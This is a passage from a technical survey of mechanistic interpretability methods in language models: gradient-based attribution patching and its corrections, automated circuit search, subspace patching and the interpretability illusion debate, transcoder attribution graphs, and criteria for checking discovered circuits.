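If this holds generally, single ablations should miss less in many current models than they do in GPT-2. But Pythia and Qwen2.5 also differ in training data and other design choices, so comparing them can't show that grouped-query attention is the cause. The induction test by Gong and colleagues gives some reason to doubt that it is. In Qwen2.5-7B, removing the top four induction heads and the ten heads chosen by growth score did 22 times as much damage as removing the same four and ten random heads. In Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, which also use grouped-query attention, the ratio was about 3, within the range of 1.9 to 6.6 for the models with standard attention. This suggests that Qwen2.5 may be unusual for reasons other than its grouped queries, although the ratio doesn't directly measure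 concentration. A stronger test would train two models that differ only in attention type and compare their circuits.

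## Gradient approximations and automated search

Patching needs one run per component, and a large model can have too many components to test even one at a time. Testing combinations multiplies the number of runs. The number of components depends on how finely a researcher divides the model. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) calculate in *AtP* that a 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla 70B involves 2.7 billion neuron activations, counting each neuron at each token position. Researchers therefore estimate most effects from gradients, and automated searches use such estimates to decide which parts of a model to keep. The estimates add their own errors to those of patching.

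### One gradient for every component

The gradient of the output with respect to an activation gives the rate at which the output changes when each coordinate of the activation changes slightly. A backward pass, the same calculation that trains neural networks, computes the gradients for all activations at once. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, used this to approximate activation patching. Let $a$ be a component's activation in the run that would receive the patch, $\delta$ the difference between the replacement and $a$, and $M$ the output measure as a function of this activation. The change in output is then

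$$\Delta = M(a + \delta) - M(a) \approx \nabla M(a) \cdot \delta$$

Measuring $\Delta$ directly takes a separate run for each component. The estimate on the right covers all components with one forward pass on each of the two prompts, to store the activations, and one backward pass through the run that would receive the patch. A backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes, so the total is equivalent to about four forward passes. GPT-2 XL has 1,200 heads, so patching each head at each position of a 100-token prompt would take 120,000 forward passes. Nanda puts the speed-up at about 30,000 times.

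The gradient estimate is exact if the output changes linearly with the activation. Nanda found it decent for small activations, such as the output of one head, and bad for large ones, such as a whole residual stream. Researchers therefore use it as a screen and check only the highest-scoring components with real patches, so components with estimates near zero go unchecked.

### When the gradient is zero

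Suppose the output is $\min(x, 1)$, and a component's activation $x$ is 3 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Noising the component lowers the output from 1 to 0, so $\Delta = -1$. But the gradient at $x = 3$ is zero, so the gradient estimate is also zero and the component looks irrelevant. Denoising starts from $x = 0$, where the gradient is 1, so the estimate is 3, which makes the component look three times as important as the true change of 1.

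Using the KL divergence from the intact model as the output measure causes this failure for every component at once. The divergence is zero when nothing has been patched and can't be negative, so the intact model is at a minimum, where all gradients are zero. For this reason, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) used other measures, such as the logit difference, in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*.

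### Two kinds of missed component

Kramár and colleagues compared gradient-based estimates of patching effects with the real effects in Pythia models of 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They found two common causes of false negatives and corrected for them in a method called AtP\*.

*Saturated attention* is a real example of the flat function above. If a head divides its attention between two tokens, the weight on one of them is $1/(1+e^{-s})$, where $s$ is its score minus the other token's score. Suppose patching the head's query moves $s$ from 6 to 0. The weight falls from 0.998 to 0.5, a change of −0.498. The slope at 6 is about 0.0025, so the gradient predicts a change of −0.015, about 34 times too small. The gradient approximation can therefore make a head's query look unimportant when the head attends almost entirely to one token.

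To correct this, Kramár and colleagues compute the new attention weights exactly and use the gradient only for what comes after them. For a query, they combine the corrupted query with the clean keys, apply softmax, and calculate

$$\hat\Delta = (A_{\text{patched}} - A_{\text{clean}}) \cdot \frac{\partial M}{\partial A}$$

where $A$ is the head's vector of attention weights at that position. Keys work the same way, except that one key affects the weights at every later position. Correcting all the queries and keys together costs less than two forward passes.

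*Cancellation* occurs when a component's direct effect on the output and its indirect effect through later layers have opposite signs, so that small errors in estimating them can hide most of the total effect. Suppose a component directly adds 10 and later layers respond by subtracting 9, for a total effect of 1. If the gradient overstates the later layers' response by 11%, the estimate is 10 − 9.99 = 0.01, a hundredth of the true effect.

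The remedy, GradDrop, repeats the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer, and averages the absolute values of the estimates. In the example, blocking the layer that responds leaves the full 10. If one layer of a twelve-layer model produces the whole response, the averaged score is 0.92. This is close to the true effect of 1 only by coincidence, but the component no longer disappears from the ranking.

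Cancellation between direct and indirect effects only partly explains GradDrop's largest corrections in Pythia-12B. Of the three neurons missed most badly, two had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times their total effects, as expected if cancellation caused the misses. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation there must have been between indirect routes. For attention components in the same model, most of the improvement came from recomputing the softmax. Cancellation tends to depend on the prompt, so GradDrop helps less when researchers average over many prompts.

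### How large could a missed effect be?

Neither correction guarantees that nothing important is left out, so Kramár and colleagues also propose a way to put a limit on the largest missed effect:

1. Set aside the components with the highest estimates.
2. Run the model many times, each time patching a random subset of the remaining components.
3. For each component, subtract the average change in output when it was not in the subset from the average change when it was.
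4. Find the smallest effect size that a statistical test can rule out, at a chosen confidence level, for every remaining component.

If effects simply add up, the contributions of the other components cancel on average in the third step, leaving the component's own effect. Because every run provides information about all the components, this can take much less compute than patching each one. The test also assumes that the measured changes are roughly normally distributed, which Kramár and colleagues found to be mostly true.

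The limit applies to the effects of patching one component at a time, so it does little to prevent redundant components from being missed. Suppose A and B are inputs to an OR gate, and each run patches every component with a probability of 1%. When A is patched, the output changes only in the 1% of runs that also patch B. The average difference is therefore 0.01, and with enough runs the test will rule out any sizeable effect for A, just as patching A alone would.

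### Following the curve

Another way to handle a curved function is to take the gradient at several points between the two activations. Integrated gradients averages the gradients along a straight line from one activation to the other and multiplies the average by the difference. In the attention example, using the slopes at five points (1.2, 2.4, 3.6, 4.8 and 6) gives an estimate of −0.349, and more points bring it closer to −0.498.

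*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) reports that a single gradient can predict the effects of ablation poorly. McCann trained a toy transformer with 104,000 parameters to track nested brackets, then used attribution patching to predict how mean ablation would change its loss. The predictions correlated negatively with the measured effects in three of five training runs, and the best correlation was 0.585. McCann attributes this to training having brought the loss close to a minimum, where the gradient is small and noisy. Integrated gradients reached correlations above 0.9995, but the integral of the gradient along the line from the original activations to the ablated ones equals the effect by definition. In Pythia-70M, the correlation was 0.05 for attribution patching and 0.98 for integrated gradients. That comparison used only six data points, one per layer, and Nanda had already warned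 that attribution patching works badly on large activations.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, correct the estimate with the next term of the Taylor series:

$$\hat\Delta_2 = \nabla M(a)\cdot\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H \delta$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $M$. The added term can be calculated without constructing the whole matrix, by differentiating the gradient once more in the direction of $\delta$. A one-step correction can fail if the patch is large, so they also split the patch into equal steps and recalculate both terms at the start of each. The table applies these methods to the attention example.

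| Method | Estimated change in attention weight |
|---|---|
| Attribution patching | −0.015 |
| Second-order correction, one step | −0.059 |
| Integrated gradients, five points | −0.349 |
| Second-order correction, five steps | −0.488 |
| *True change* | *−0.498* |

Zhang and Wang argue that most of the error in the gradient approximation comes from curvature in the rest of the network rather than from the nonlinearity at the component itself. Across three model families, the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of the neuron's own activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Correcting for only the local curvature produced errors above 750%, worse than making no correction. They conclude that earlier local fixes such as AtP\* are incomplete, but their comparison leaves out AtP\* because it scores different units.

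They tested their corrections on real language models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. The next table gives the average error for the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One step | Five steps | Integrated gradients, ten points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
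| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | Too costly |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual recall | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | Too costly |

The correction does not work reliably across models and tasks. In Pythia-410M, the patches were so large that the one-step correction overshot and more than doubled the error. On factual recall in Llama, even five steps barely helped.

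Correcting every component would lose much of the speed advantage. Zhang and Wang therefore divide the size of the second-order term by the size of the first-order estimate and correct only the components where this ratio is high. In the attention example, the ratio is about 3. In Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were wrong by more than half, but it flagged 40% of all components, and only 36% of those had errors that large.

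In GPT-2 small, the Previous Token head 4.11 had the seventh-largest true effect, but attribution patching ranked it only 27th. It was flagged for correction because of its ratio of 1.32, and the correction moved it up to 12th. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) presents a later method that measures the exact effects of patching a few components, learns how the estimates err, and uses this to correct the estimates for other components or prompts.

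All of these corrections are meant to reproduce the result of patching one component. The interaction effect between that component and the rest of the model depends on second derivatives that combine the component's change with changes elsewhere, but the term $\delta^\top H\delta$ contains only the component's own change. Even a perfectly corrected estimate would therefore give a redundant head a score of zero.

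### Automated circuit search

Individual scores don't yet make a circuit. ACDC, which Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, introduced, searches for one by removing edges:

1. Start with the whole graph of heads and MLPs, and visit its nodes in order from the output back to the input.
2. At each node, take one incoming edge and replace its activation with the one from the corrupted prompt.
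3. If this raises the KL divergence from the intact model by less than a threshold, leave the edge corrupted for the rest of the search. Otherwise, restore it.
4. Continue until every edge has been tested.

On the later-year task in GPT-2 small, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, and researchers had already found all 68 by hand. It was less reliable on IOI. When it used the logit difference, it missed the Negative Name Movers, because removing these heads raises the logit difference. When it used KL divergence, it found them only at very low thresholds, where it also kept many more edges.

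ACDC needs a run for every edge it tests. Syed and colleagues' edge attribution patching replaces these runs with a gradient-based estimate of each edge's effect. It multiplies the change in the edge's activation by the gradient at the receiving component, then keeps the $k$ edges with the largest absolute scores. On two of three tasks, its circuits matched those found manually in earlier work more closely than ACDC's did.

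The scores can be inaccurate despite this success. In a four-layer, attention-only model that completes Python documentation, they explained only 27% of the variation in real patching effects and overstated those effects about twofold. A rough ranking may be enough to recover most of a known circuit, and the known circuits are imperfect. Syed and colleagues got better results by running ACDC on the edges the gradient method kept. This second search can remove edges that don't belong, but it can't restore any that the gradient method missed.

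Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, combined edge attribution patching with integrated gradients. They blend the embeddings of the clean and corrupted prompts in several proportions, run the model on each blend, and average the gradients:

$$\text{score}(u \to v) = (z'_u - z_u)\cdot\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_v L\!\left(z' + \tfrac{k}{m}(z - z')\right)$$

Here $z$ and $z'$ are the clean and corrupted embeddings, $z_u$ and $z'_u$ the outputs of component $u$ on the two prompts, and $\nabla_v L$ the gradient of the loss with respect to the input of component $v$. Five blends were enough in practice. On six tasks in GPT-2 small, the resulting circuits reproduced the model's behaviour at least as well as those from a single gradient. The method also works with KL divergence, because the gradient is no longer zero on the blended prompts. Circuits built from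 real patching scores still did better in some cases.

### Two paths that do the same job

Conmy and colleagues built a toy transformer to show how these searches handle redundancy. It has one layer with two heads, which output $x$ and $y$, and an MLP that computes

$$1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x - y)$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Both heads output 1, so the MLP outputs 1. ACDC keeps only one of the two paths, like any search that tests the inputs of an OR gate in turn. Without the first head, the output is still $1 - \text{ReLU}(0) = 1$, so ACDC discards that edge. Without the second head as well, the output falls to $1 - \text{ReLU}(1) = 0$, so it keeps that one.

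A gradient-based method that Conmy and colleagues tested kept neither head. With both heads active, the ReLU receives −1, where it is flat, so both gradients are zero. A greedy search can detect the second head after removing the first, but gradients computed in the intact model miss both.

Blending the prompts could help in such cases. If $x$ and $y$ rise from 0 to 1 together, each has a slope of 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second half, so each gets a score of 0.5. If only $x$ varies while $y$ stays at 1, the slope in $x$ is zero throughout. Blending therefore approximates single-head patching less accurately here, but it better identifies which heads can perform the function. Real backup heads may not change in step with the heads they replace, so we can't tell from this idealized gate how often blending would find them.

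Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, found the same kind of redundancy inside single attention heads. Suppose a head gives two tokens weights of 0.5 each, their values are both 1, and a third token with the value 0 gets almost no attention. If a researcher suppresses one token's attention score, softmax shifts its weight to the other, and the head still outputs 1. Only suppressing both changes the output. The gradient with respect to the score $a_j$ reflects this:

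$$\frac{\partial M}{\partial a_j} = s_j \sum_{k \ne j} s_k\,(g_j - g_k)$$

$s_k$ is the attention weight on token $k$, and $g_k$ is the gradient of the output with respect to that weight. If the tokens that receive most of the attention contribute equally, the differences $g_j - g_k$ vanish, and so does the gradient through the attention score. Any query or key that influences the answer through this score then looks unimportant. Edin and colleagues report this effect in all the language models and inputs they examined.

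Their method, GIM, changes the backward pass in three ways to approximate the effect of suppressing several scores at once:

- It recomputes softmax at a higher temperature, which spreads the attention more evenly. If the weights in the example become 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, the gradient for the first score rises from about 0 to 0.4 × 0.2 × 1 = 0.08.
- It treats the scale in layer normalization as fixed, which removes the self-repair that comes from rescaling.
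- It halves gradients where two quantities that depend on the same input are multiplied. If an input of 3 produces a query of 12 and a key of 15, their product is 180. Setting the input to zero removes 180, but the ordinary gradient predicts 360 because it counts the full change once through the query and once through the key.

GIM did well on a benchmark of circuit-finding methods, but Zhang and Wang found it significantly worse than plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks. On IOI in GPT-2 small, its error was 54.7%, compared with 18.1% for attribution patching. The results are compatible because Zhang and Wang scored each method by how well it predicts the effect of patching one component, and a method that gives credit to redundant components must do worse on that test. Some of GIM's error may have other causes, though. Edin and colleagues chose the temperature adjustment by trial,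 because it approximated joint ablation well, rather than deriving it.

The choice of measure matters just as much in *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (Ye, 2026). Ye trained toy transformers with four layers, 16 heads and four MLPs to reverse or sort lists of numbers, then tested them on longer lists than those in training. The rank correlation between each component's gradient and the damage from ablating it was 0.72 for reversal but only 0.27 for sorting, and −0.18 in one sorting run. Ye measured the size of the gradient with respect to a component's weights, which doesn't account for how far a patch would move the activation. The study therefore tests a common pruning heuristic rather than attribution patching.

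In the sorting models, second-layer heads often had large gradients even though ablating them one at a time did little. Ye calls such components "Gradient Bloats". Ablating one lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average, while ablating all of a model's bloats together lowered it by 43.8 points. In one run, ablating them separately slightly improved accuracy on average, but ablating them together lowered it from 73% to zero. The models had three or four such heads each on average, so the joint damage was probably closer to four times the sum of the separate effects than to the 14 times Ye reports, which compares the damage from ablating the whole group with the average damage from ablating one head.

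Ye concludes that the gradient overvalues these heads, but the joint ablation suggests that their high gradient ranking was correct and that single ablation undervalued them because they could compensate for one another's removal. The gradient measure errs more clearly on the heads with small gradients in the last layer. On reversal, removing the two components that the gradient most undervalued lowered accuracy by 36.4 points, compared with 10.1 for the two it most overvalued.

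## Functions that do not match heads, neurons or features

Patching, ablation and the searches built on them all score units that the researcher chose in advance, usually heads, MLP layers or neurons. Training does not force a model's functions to match these units. Ablating a head that does several jobs shows that the head matters, but not which of its jobs mattered. Each head may also look unimportant to a job that several heads share.

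### Heads with several jobs, jobs with several heads

*Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) estimates how many heads in GPT-2 small perform more than one kind of task. For each of the 144 heads, the paper examined the ten learned patterns most strongly associated with the head's output. All ten were closely related in only 14 heads, which suggests that about 90% of heads perform at least two kinds of task. This figure depends on human judgements of which patterns are related, but an ablation experiment that did not use the learned patterns confirmed that one head in layer 10 performs two separate tasks. Kadem and Zheng suggest that each head in larger models performs even more functions.

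*Summing Up the Facts* (2024) discusses the hypothesis that attention heads work in groups, with a different group in each context. The hypothesis is hard to demonstrate. The paper points out that models often have several induction heads or Name Movers, but redundancy would explain that equally well.

Such sharing can make the results of an ablation study misleading. Suppose two heads write to three coordinates of the residual stream. The first coordinate controls quotation marks, the second controls verb tense, and the third determines which of two names a later head copies. Head 1 writes (4, 0, 1) and head 2 writes (0, 4, 1). The later head copies the right name whenever the third coordinate is at least 1.

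| Heads running | Quotation marks | Verb tense | Name signal | Right name? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 4 | 4 | 2 | Yes |
| Only head 2 | 0 | 4 | 1 | Yes |
| Only head 1 | 4 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |

Ablating either head removes an unrelated function and leaves the choice of name intact, so a researcher would probably label one a quotation head and the other a tense head. Ablating both breaks the choice of name, but it also breaks everything else, so the result looks like general damage. To isolate the function that chooses the name, the researcher would have to change only the third coordinate, in both heads at once.

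### Patching along a direction

Subspace patching does this. Let $v$ be a vector of length 1, and let $a_A$ and $a_B$ be a component's activations on prompts A and B. To patch from A into B along $v$, a researcher replaces $a_B$ with

$$a_B + (v^\top a_A - v^\top a_B)\,v$$

Patching along a direction $v$ copies the activation's coordinate along $v$ and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds $v$ by gradient descent, adjusting the direction until patching along it changes the model's answers as the researcher's hypothesis predicts.

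Two S-Inhibition heads in layer 8 help carry the position signal in the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, looked for this signal using distributed alignment search (DAS). Patching along one direction in the combined output of that layer's attention heads produced the predicted answer about 48% of the time. The rate was below 20% for the two S-Inhibition heads together and 0% for each head alone.

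The signal seems to extend over more heads than the published circuit includes. No single head was enough to change the answer, but this does not mean that the other heads in the layer carry much of the signal. The score counts only changed answers, so a head that moved the logit difference halfway would also get 0%.

### The subspace illusion

A direction found by search can work through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use, like the ones Liu and Chen planted. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how DAS can find such a pathway even when nobody planted one.

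Their simplest example is a network that turns an input $x$ into three hidden numbers, $(x, 0, x)$, and outputs

$$0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3 = x$$

The first number varies with the input but doesn't affect the output (it is "disconnected"). The second could affect the output but is always zero (it is "dormant"). Only the third carries the input to the output.

Suppose a researcher patches from a run on input 5 into a run on input 1. Patching the third number changes the hidden state from (1, 0, 1) to (1, 0, 5), and the output becomes 5, as it should. Patching along $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ instead changes the state to (3, 2, 1), and the output is again $2 \cdot 2 + 1 = 5$. This happens because the disconnected first number differs by 4 between the runs, and the patch adds half of that difference to the dormant second number. Patching either of these numbers alone would not change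 the output.

In each MLP layer of GPT-2 small, an output matrix maps 3,072 neurons to the 768 dimensions of the residual stream, so neuron activity can vary in at least 2,304 dimensions without affecting anything later in the model.

Makelov and colleagues tested for the illusion in the IOI circuit. MLP 8 lies between the S-Inhibition heads, which write the position signal, and the Name Movers, which read it. Wang and colleagues had found no important role for this layer. The table shows how much each patch lowered the logit difference, as a percentage of its original value. Above 100%, the wrong name has the higher logit on average.

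| What the patch changes | MLP 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |
| Direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| That direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Only the disconnected part | 0% | 13.9% |

In the MLP, patching the direction had a large effect, but replacing the whole activation slightly helped the model. Most of the effect also vanished when the researchers removed the part of the direction that can't influence later components. In the residual stream, all three of the main patches worked. Every direction there is connected to some later component, so the researchers counted only what the Name Movers' queries can read as connected. In the most telling control, they replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers, and DAS still found a direction with an even stronger effect, which can't reflect anything the layer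 learned.

The same pattern appears in factual recall. In GPT-2 XL, patching one direction in an MLP layer from a prompt about the Colosseum could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Removing the disconnected part of that direction, or patching all of the layer's neurons, eliminated the effect.

This also helps explain an earlier finding about ROME, a technique that rewrites a fact by changing one MLP layer's output matrix. ROME succeeds even in layers that don't seem to store the fact. Makelov and colleagues show that in layers 20–35, a ROME edit is close to an intervention along one direction, and that this intervention fails without its disconnected part. A successful edit is therefore poor evidence of where the model stores the fact.

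The whole-layer patch could instead be the misleading one. In the toy network, patching along $(1, -1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ lowers the output by 4, while patching along $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ raises it by 4. Both directions may carry the input and their effects may cancel out, in which case patching the whole activation hides two real pathways. Makelov and colleagues accept that this is possible but think it unlikely in real models. They argue that nearly every MLP layer between two communicating components should contain such a direction, and that it would be surprising if all those layers took part in the task.

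### The case against calling it an illusion

Wu and colleagues, several of whom developed DAS, reply that these directions reflect how networks represent information. Activations naturally vary in ways that later layers ignore, so a direction that follows this variation will usually have a disconnected part, even if the model uses the direction.

To show this, they applied the test to the third hidden number in the toy network, which everyone agrees is the right answer. Its direction, (0, 0, 1), splits into a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a connected part, (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching from input 5 into input 1 along only the connected part gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would reject the correct direction.

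This calculation depends on leaving the connected part at its reduced length. Wu and colleagues say that Makelov and colleagues' code rescales it to length 1, and they expect this to make the loss larger. In this example, rescaling instead restores the output to 5. But it also restores the output for the illusory direction, because a network with a single output has only one connected direction, so the toy network can't show whether the test works. In GPT-2 small, where the connected space has hundreds of dimensions, the test did distinguish the MLP from the residual stream.

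Wu and colleagues also object to the experiments. Patching the MLP direction changed the model's answer on only 4.2% of IOI prompts, which they interpret as a failure to find any relevant structure. They add that a large percentage change in the logit difference can mean little. For example, if the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference halves. Makelov and colleagues argue that a reduction of nearly half is a lot for one component, since three such components could reverse the answer. On a typical IOI prompt, with a logit difference of 3.5, a reduction of that size would cut the odds in favour of "Mary" by a factor of about five.

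The objection to the factual recall experiment is stronger because the experiment trained and tested each direction on the same single pair of facts. The direction may therefore only insert one particular answer. The IOI experiment doesn't have this weakness, because it tested the direction on new names, objects and sentence templates.

The dispute is partly about what a direction is supposed to explain. Any direction that works is enough for controlling a model, but locating a function requires knowing that the model uses the direction on an ordinary run. The result with random weights shows that a successful patch can't establish this. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching for directions in the residual stream, where the outputs of earlier components can't bypass the patch, and checking which components write to and read from the direction.

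### Whether a head carries the role assigned to it

Even a head that passes several standard tests may not do the job its label suggests. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, separates four kinds of evidence about a head:

- *Necessity*: removing the head damages the behaviour.
- *Decodability*: a simple classifier can read information about the task from the head's output.
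- *Reversal*: after an ablation, restoring the head's original output repairs the damage.
- *Transfer*: moving the head's output into a different prompt makes the model perform the original prompt's computation.

Quirke tested heads in three models with seven to eight billion parameters, using short questions about arithmetic, comparisons, digits, dates and times. One head in Qwen2.5-7B looked like a strong candidate for selecting the operation in problems about clock times. Removing a set of five heads that included this one did almost four times as much damage to these problems as to any other type. Restoring the head's output on the prompt repaired 82% of the damage from ablating it.

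Quirke then copied the head's output from an addition problem into a matching subtraction problem. This raised the log probability of the addition answer by 1.209, but a control patch from a prompt with the same operation as the target raised it by 1.338. The head was therefore passing on something broader about the prompt. Without the control, the first result would have suggested that the head carried "add" across. The head is also in the model's first layer, where it can read only the tokens and their positions, so it could hardly hold the result of much computation.

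In Quirke's main comparison, eight heads or sets of heads passed the first three tests, but none of them passed the fourth. Five had almost no effect or an effect in the wrong direction, and the other three had effects similar to those of the controls.

The failures don't prove that the heads lack the assigned roles. As a positive control, Quirke took a vector already known to carry a task and added it to Qwen's activations. This raised the success rate from 26.7% to 80.0% on prompts that left the task open. But the transfer test requires overriding a prompt that asks for something else, and the vector never did that. An override did work in a small transformer trained for the purpose, but only in one of three training runs, and the signal was in the residual stream rather than in a head. The full test covered only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and question type. It could also have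 missed a role shared by several heads, or by heads and MLPs.

### Features as better units

Many researchers now analyze units learned from the model's activations instead of heads and neurons. The motivation is superposition, the idea that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction instead of its own neuron. For example, two neurons can represent three concepts as directions 120 degrees apart, as long as the concepts rarely occur together. Each neuron then responds to more than one concept.

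A sparse autoencoder tries to recover these directions by approximating an activation $x$ as

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

where $b$ is a constant, $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, and $f_i(x)$ is how active the feature is. Training rewards an accurate approximation and penalizes having many active features, so each activation becomes a sum of a few features. Researchers label a feature by reading texts on which it is active.

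Sparse autoencoders describe what an activation contains, but not how the next MLP transforms it. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda explain that a single feature typically involves many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, which makes the connections between features hard to trace. They instead use transcoders, which have the same sparse form but predict an MLP's output from its input, so that transcoder features replace the neurons in the analysis.

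In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) build attribution graphs from a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads from one layer and writes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later layers. For a given prompt, they replace the MLPs with the transcoder, freeze the attention weights and layer normalization scales, and add back the difference between the MLPs' outputs and the transcoder's. The direct connections between features are then linear, so each connection's strength is the source feature's activation times a fixed weight, and a feature's total input is the sum of its incoming connections.

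Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. The model answered "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, which promoted "Austin", and "Dallas" features also promoted "Austin" directly. When the researchers suppressed the "Texas" features and activated "California" ones, the model answered "Sacramento". A search over heads might have found where the information moved without showing that it represented Texas.

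### What the graphs lose

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from the method for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. One reason it often fell short is that transcoders are inaccurate. In an 18-layer research model, replacing the MLPs with the largest transcoder preserved the most likely next token on only half of the test prompts.

Error nodes stand for the part of the model's computation that the graph's features don't capture. They make the graph's output match the model's exactly, so this match isn't evidence that the graph describes the right mechanism. They also have no inputs, so a trace that reaches one ends there. In one example from Ameisen and colleagues, only 61% of the influence on the answer could be traced back to the words of the prompt. In another, a user disguised a request for malware with scrambled spelling and capital letters, and the model refused. Almost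 every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so the graph couldn't show what had triggered the refusal. *What is the functional role of SAE errors* reports that error nodes matter most on complex, rare or unusual prompts, which are often the ones a safety auditor cares about.

Attribution graphs freeze attention patterns, so they don't show why heads attend where they do. QK attributions were designed to explain this. The graphs also show only active features. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for familiar names suppress features for being unable to answer. If that suppression causes the model to invent an answer, the explanation depends on a feature being inactive, which the default graph doesn't show.

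A transcoder may also reproduce the right outputs by the wrong steps. If one layer turns A into B and the next turns B into C, a cross-layer transcoder can learn to produce B and C directly from A. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows this in a toy model with a known mechanism and finds that the usual penalty on active features encourages it. The evidence from real language models, where the true steps are unknown, is preliminary. Ameisen and colleagues compared the effects of interventions in a model and in its transcoder-based replacement. The effects pointed in similar directions one layer after the intervention (a cosine of about 0.8), but the discrepancies grew substantially over further layers.

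Features can fail to match functions in the same ways heads do. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", and no single feature was active on all of them. A group of narrower features shared the function of saying "during", and the researchers had to group them by hand. Redundancy also remains a problem. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026) ablated transcoder features one at a time and found that most had no effect. On average, only about 185 features in Gemma-2-2B and 255 in Llama-3.2-1B had an effect, so a search that ablated single features had to rank the rest at random.

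### One task, two descriptions

The later-year task in GPT-2 small allows a direct comparison between learned features and the model's own components. In 2023, Hanna, Liu and Variengien found that neurons in certain MLP layers lower the scores of years before the starting year and raise the scores of later ones. For *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, the interpretability company Goodfire trained a cross-layer transcoder with 589,824 features on the same model and built an attribution graph for the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17".

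The two accounts broadly agree. The graph has dense connections from the starting year to the final position, and the most influential features at that position promote larger numbers. This fits the earlier patching results, in which a few attention heads affected the task. But because attention is frozen, the graph doesn't identify which heads moved the year or show why they attended to it. Goodfire compares features with neurons in detail but doesn't test the part of the circuit made of heads.

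The differences appear when the starting year changes. For the neurons in the 2023 study, the cut-off between lowered and raised scores moves with the starting year, as the task requires. The feature most strongly connected to "18" instead favours years after 12, and especially after 60, almost regardless of the starting year. On the prompt about 1711, a general preference for large numbers looks just like a comparison with 11. Other features contribute only for certain starting years, one for those between 06 and 14 and another for 11 alone.

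Some influential features have no obvious counterpart in the earlier account. One promotes even numbers after odd starting years and also activates before the second half of pairs such as "pros and cons". Another promotes small numbers, which works against the right answer.

It isn't clear which description is closer to the model's computation. Goodfire selected features using one prompt, while the earlier study combined results from many, so averaging might remove some of the odd features. The transcoder's penalty on active features may also have split one general comparison into many narrow ones. Goodfire measured each feature's direct contribution to the logits, which leaves out its effects through other features. Ablating the features in GPT-2 small across many starting years would show whether the model depends on the narrow cases or whether the transcoder created them.

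## Checking a discovered circuit

The usual way to test a discovered circuit as a whole is to ablate everything outside it and check whether the circuit can still do the task. A good score does not prove that the circuit is complete, though it is easily mistaken for proof.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues judged their IOI circuit by three criteria that later work reused or modified. Let $F(X)$ be the average logit difference when only the components in $X$ run normally and the rest are ablated. Let $M$ be the whole model, $C$ the circuit, $v$ a single component and $K$ a set of components to remove.

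- *Faithfulness*: $|F(M) - F(C)|$ is small.
- *Completeness*: $|F(M \setminus K) - F(C \setminus K)|$ is small for every $K \subseteq C$.
- *Minimality*: for every $v$ in $C$, there is some $K \subseteq C \setminus \{v\}$ for which $|F(C \setminus K) - F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\}))|$ is large.

Suppose a model has a main head A, a backup head B and an irrelevant head N, and outputs 1 if either A or B is running.

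| Circuit | Faithful? | Complete? | Minimal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| N | No, it outputs 0 | No | No |
| A | Yes | No, without A the model outputs 1 and the circuit 0 | Yes |
| A and B | Yes | Yes | Yes, each matters once the other is gone |
| A, B and N | Yes | Yes | No, N never matters |

Faithfulness tests detect a missing component only if nothing else in the circuit performs the same function, so a circuit can get a perfect score while omitting every backup. Completeness tests detect a missing backup because removing the component it backs up from both the circuit and the model makes them behave differently, since only the model still has the backup. Minimality tests check for unnecessary components, so they can't detect missing ones.

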